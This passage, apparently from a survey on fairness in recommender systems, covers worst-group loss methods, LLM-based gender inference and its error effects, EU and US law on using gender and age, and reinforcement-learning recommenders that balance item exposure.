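where P is the distribution of the data. D is the chi-squared divergence, the average squared amount by which the weights that turn P into Q differ from 1.

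If the divergence limit r is large enough, one possible Q consists only of the smallest group's data, so the worst-case loss is at least that group's loss. Reducing the worst-case loss then limits the loss of every group. For a group with a share α of the data, Hashimoto and colleagues set r to (1/α − 1)², which is 16 when α = 0.2. A smaller limit of 1/α − 1, or 4 in this case, is enough and makes training less pessimistic. Selecting only that fifth of the data gives its examples a weight of 5 and the rest a weight of 0, so the divergence is 0.2 × 4² + 0.8 × 1² = 4.

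In practice, training minimises the average of (loss − η)² over all examples, counting any example whose loss is below a threshold η as zero. With η = 0.5, losses of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 contribute 0, 0.01 and 0.16, so the worst-served example accounts for most of the total.

Hashimoto and colleagues also studied the feedback loop in which badly served people leave. In one simulation, two groups began equal in size, the model was about as accurate for one as for the other, and users left in proportion to the error rate they experienced. Under ordinary training, small random differences grew until one group had almost disappeared and the model's accuracy for it had fallen sharply. The new method kept accuracy for that group at about 80%.

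In a second test, people typed tweets with the help of automatic word suggestions. For tweets in African-American English, the method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of people willing to keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell slightly for tweets in standard American English. The researchers assigned the tweets, so participants did not necessarily speak the dialect they typed. The researchers also simulated the effects over time.

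The method cannot distinguish women or older users from other users with a high loss. On a film service, the worst-served people might be those with erratic tastes or careless ratings. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that the groups their method protects may differ from known demographic groups, and they consider it unsuitable for decisions about loans or admissions. The method also limits each group's loss rather than the gap between groups, so it is closer to maximin than to parity.

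A similar argument gives a minimum for a group's average long-term return. If the worst-served fifth of users have an average return of 4, any group that includes at least a fifth of users must average 4 or more. Women are 28% of MovieLens-1M users, so a platform could use this to guarantee a minimum average for them without knowing which users are women. The minimum might be far below women's true average, though, because returns vary so much among individuals.

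Rampisela proposes pairwise user unfairness, another measure that needs no labels. It compares how relevant two users' recommendations are and gives more weight to pairs with similar tastes. It can reveal that a service treats similar people differently, but it may miss a gender gap if men and women have such different histories that few mixed pairs count as similar.

### Guessing gender or age

A platform can also infer the missing labels. In *Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs*, Xin, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave language models several invented personas, asked each to guess users' gender from their histories, and took a majority vote. The guesses were right for 76.4% of MovieLens-1M users and 71.5% of Last.fm users. About 72% of MovieLens users are men, so guessing "man" every time would be almost as accurate on that dataset.

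Errors like these can make a gap look much smaller than it is. Xin and colleagues also report an F1 score, which combines two kinds of error. If men are 72% of users and are the target class for the score, the figures imply that the models correctly identified about 83% of men but only 59% of women. About 42% of the users labelled as women would then be men. If the errors were unrelated to how well the service treats users, the measured gap would be about 0.42 times the true one. A platform that allows a gap of up to 0.5 would therefore pass its own audit with a true gap of 1, because it would measure a gap of about 0.42.

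Errors in inferring gender are probably related to service quality. Women whose histories resemble men's are easier to mislabel, and a recommender trained mostly on men may serve them better than other women. The women the platform labels correctly would then be the worse-served ones, which would widen the measured gap. It is therefore hard to predict whether the overall error makes the gap look larger or smaller.

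Mistaken labels would do more direct harm in Chi and colleagues' method, because the men's extractor would process the history of a woman labelled as a man. At the accuracy given above, this would happen to about two women in five.

Xin and colleagues instead use the guesses to remove information about gender from the numbers that represent each user, which is a different goal from equal service. Another model's score for predicting gender from those numbers fell from 0.716 to 0.597, where 0.5 is chance, and recommendation accuracy barely changed. Some older fairness methods, given cruder guesses, hid gender no better than an ordinary recommender did. Xin and colleagues suggest that wrong labels make such methods adjust the wrong things.

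### What EU and US law allow

EU law does not generally ban the use of gender or age in recommendations. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) strictly limits the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation, but it does not list gender or age. Both are still personal data when linked to a user, so a platform needs a legal basis under Article 6 to use them. Article 5 also requires it to have a specific purpose and to use no more data than necessary. The same rules apply when the platform guesses a user's gender.

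The EU's Digital Services Act adds rules for platforms that carry users' own content, such as video-sharing apps. Article 27 requires them to explain the main factors behind their recommendations. Article 38 requires the very largest to offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling. It would be hard to use an extractor chosen by gender or a personal viewing history in that version.

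Directive 2004/113/EC prohibits sex discrimination in the supply of goods and services, but it exempts the content of media and advertising. It does not cover age discrimination.

In the United States, the rules depend mainly on what a service recommends. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by sex or age. In employment, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act restricts the use of sex, and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act restricts the use of age for people over 40. Some fairness methods tested on simulated loans give men and women separate policies. A lender that did this would face a serious legal problem even if it aimed for equality.

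No comparable federal law covers film or music recommendations. Title II of the Civil Rights Act, which governs places such as cinemas and hotels, does not mention sex or age. State law can go further. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act guarantees equal services in all businesses regardless of sex. In *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), a California appeals court let a lawsuit proceed that accused Facebook of violating the act by using age and gender to decide who saw insurance advertisements.

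### Recent reinforcement-learning work protects items

Much of the 2025–2026 research on fairness in reinforcement-learning recommenders is about which items get exposure. Lu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Fairness-aware Interactive Recommendation*, found that more than 90% of short videos in two Kuaishou datasets reached peak engagement within a week. Their recommender uses one policy to decide how much exposure new, mature and declining videos should get, and another to choose the videos. In a simulator with sessions of up to 20 steps, it earned 13.1% more total reward than the best competing method on one dataset and gave less popular videos fairer exposure.

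In *Fairness Begins with State*, Lu, Shi and colleagues (2026) try to remove the influence of popularity from the recommender's representation of each user. Changing only this representation, and not the policy's design or reward, improved their measure of exposure fairness by 88% and lengthened simulated sessions by 18.4%.

A third method tries to change what users like. Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation*, choose a target among less popular items and reward the recommender for moving a user's estimated preferences towards it. The reward at each step is

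user feedback + λ × (previous distance from the target − new distance).

They report longer sessions and higher total rewards than competing methods in simulation.

All three projects optimise rewards over a session, so they come closer to long-term return than the bandit studies do. But their main measures of user satisfaction average over all users. An average gain of 13% could mean the same gain for men and women, or a large gain for one and a loss for the other. Steering people towards less popular items could also help a group with unusual tastes while making the service worse for a group that prefers popular items. Reporting session length and total reward separately by gender and age, with and without the exposure rule, would show which of these happens.
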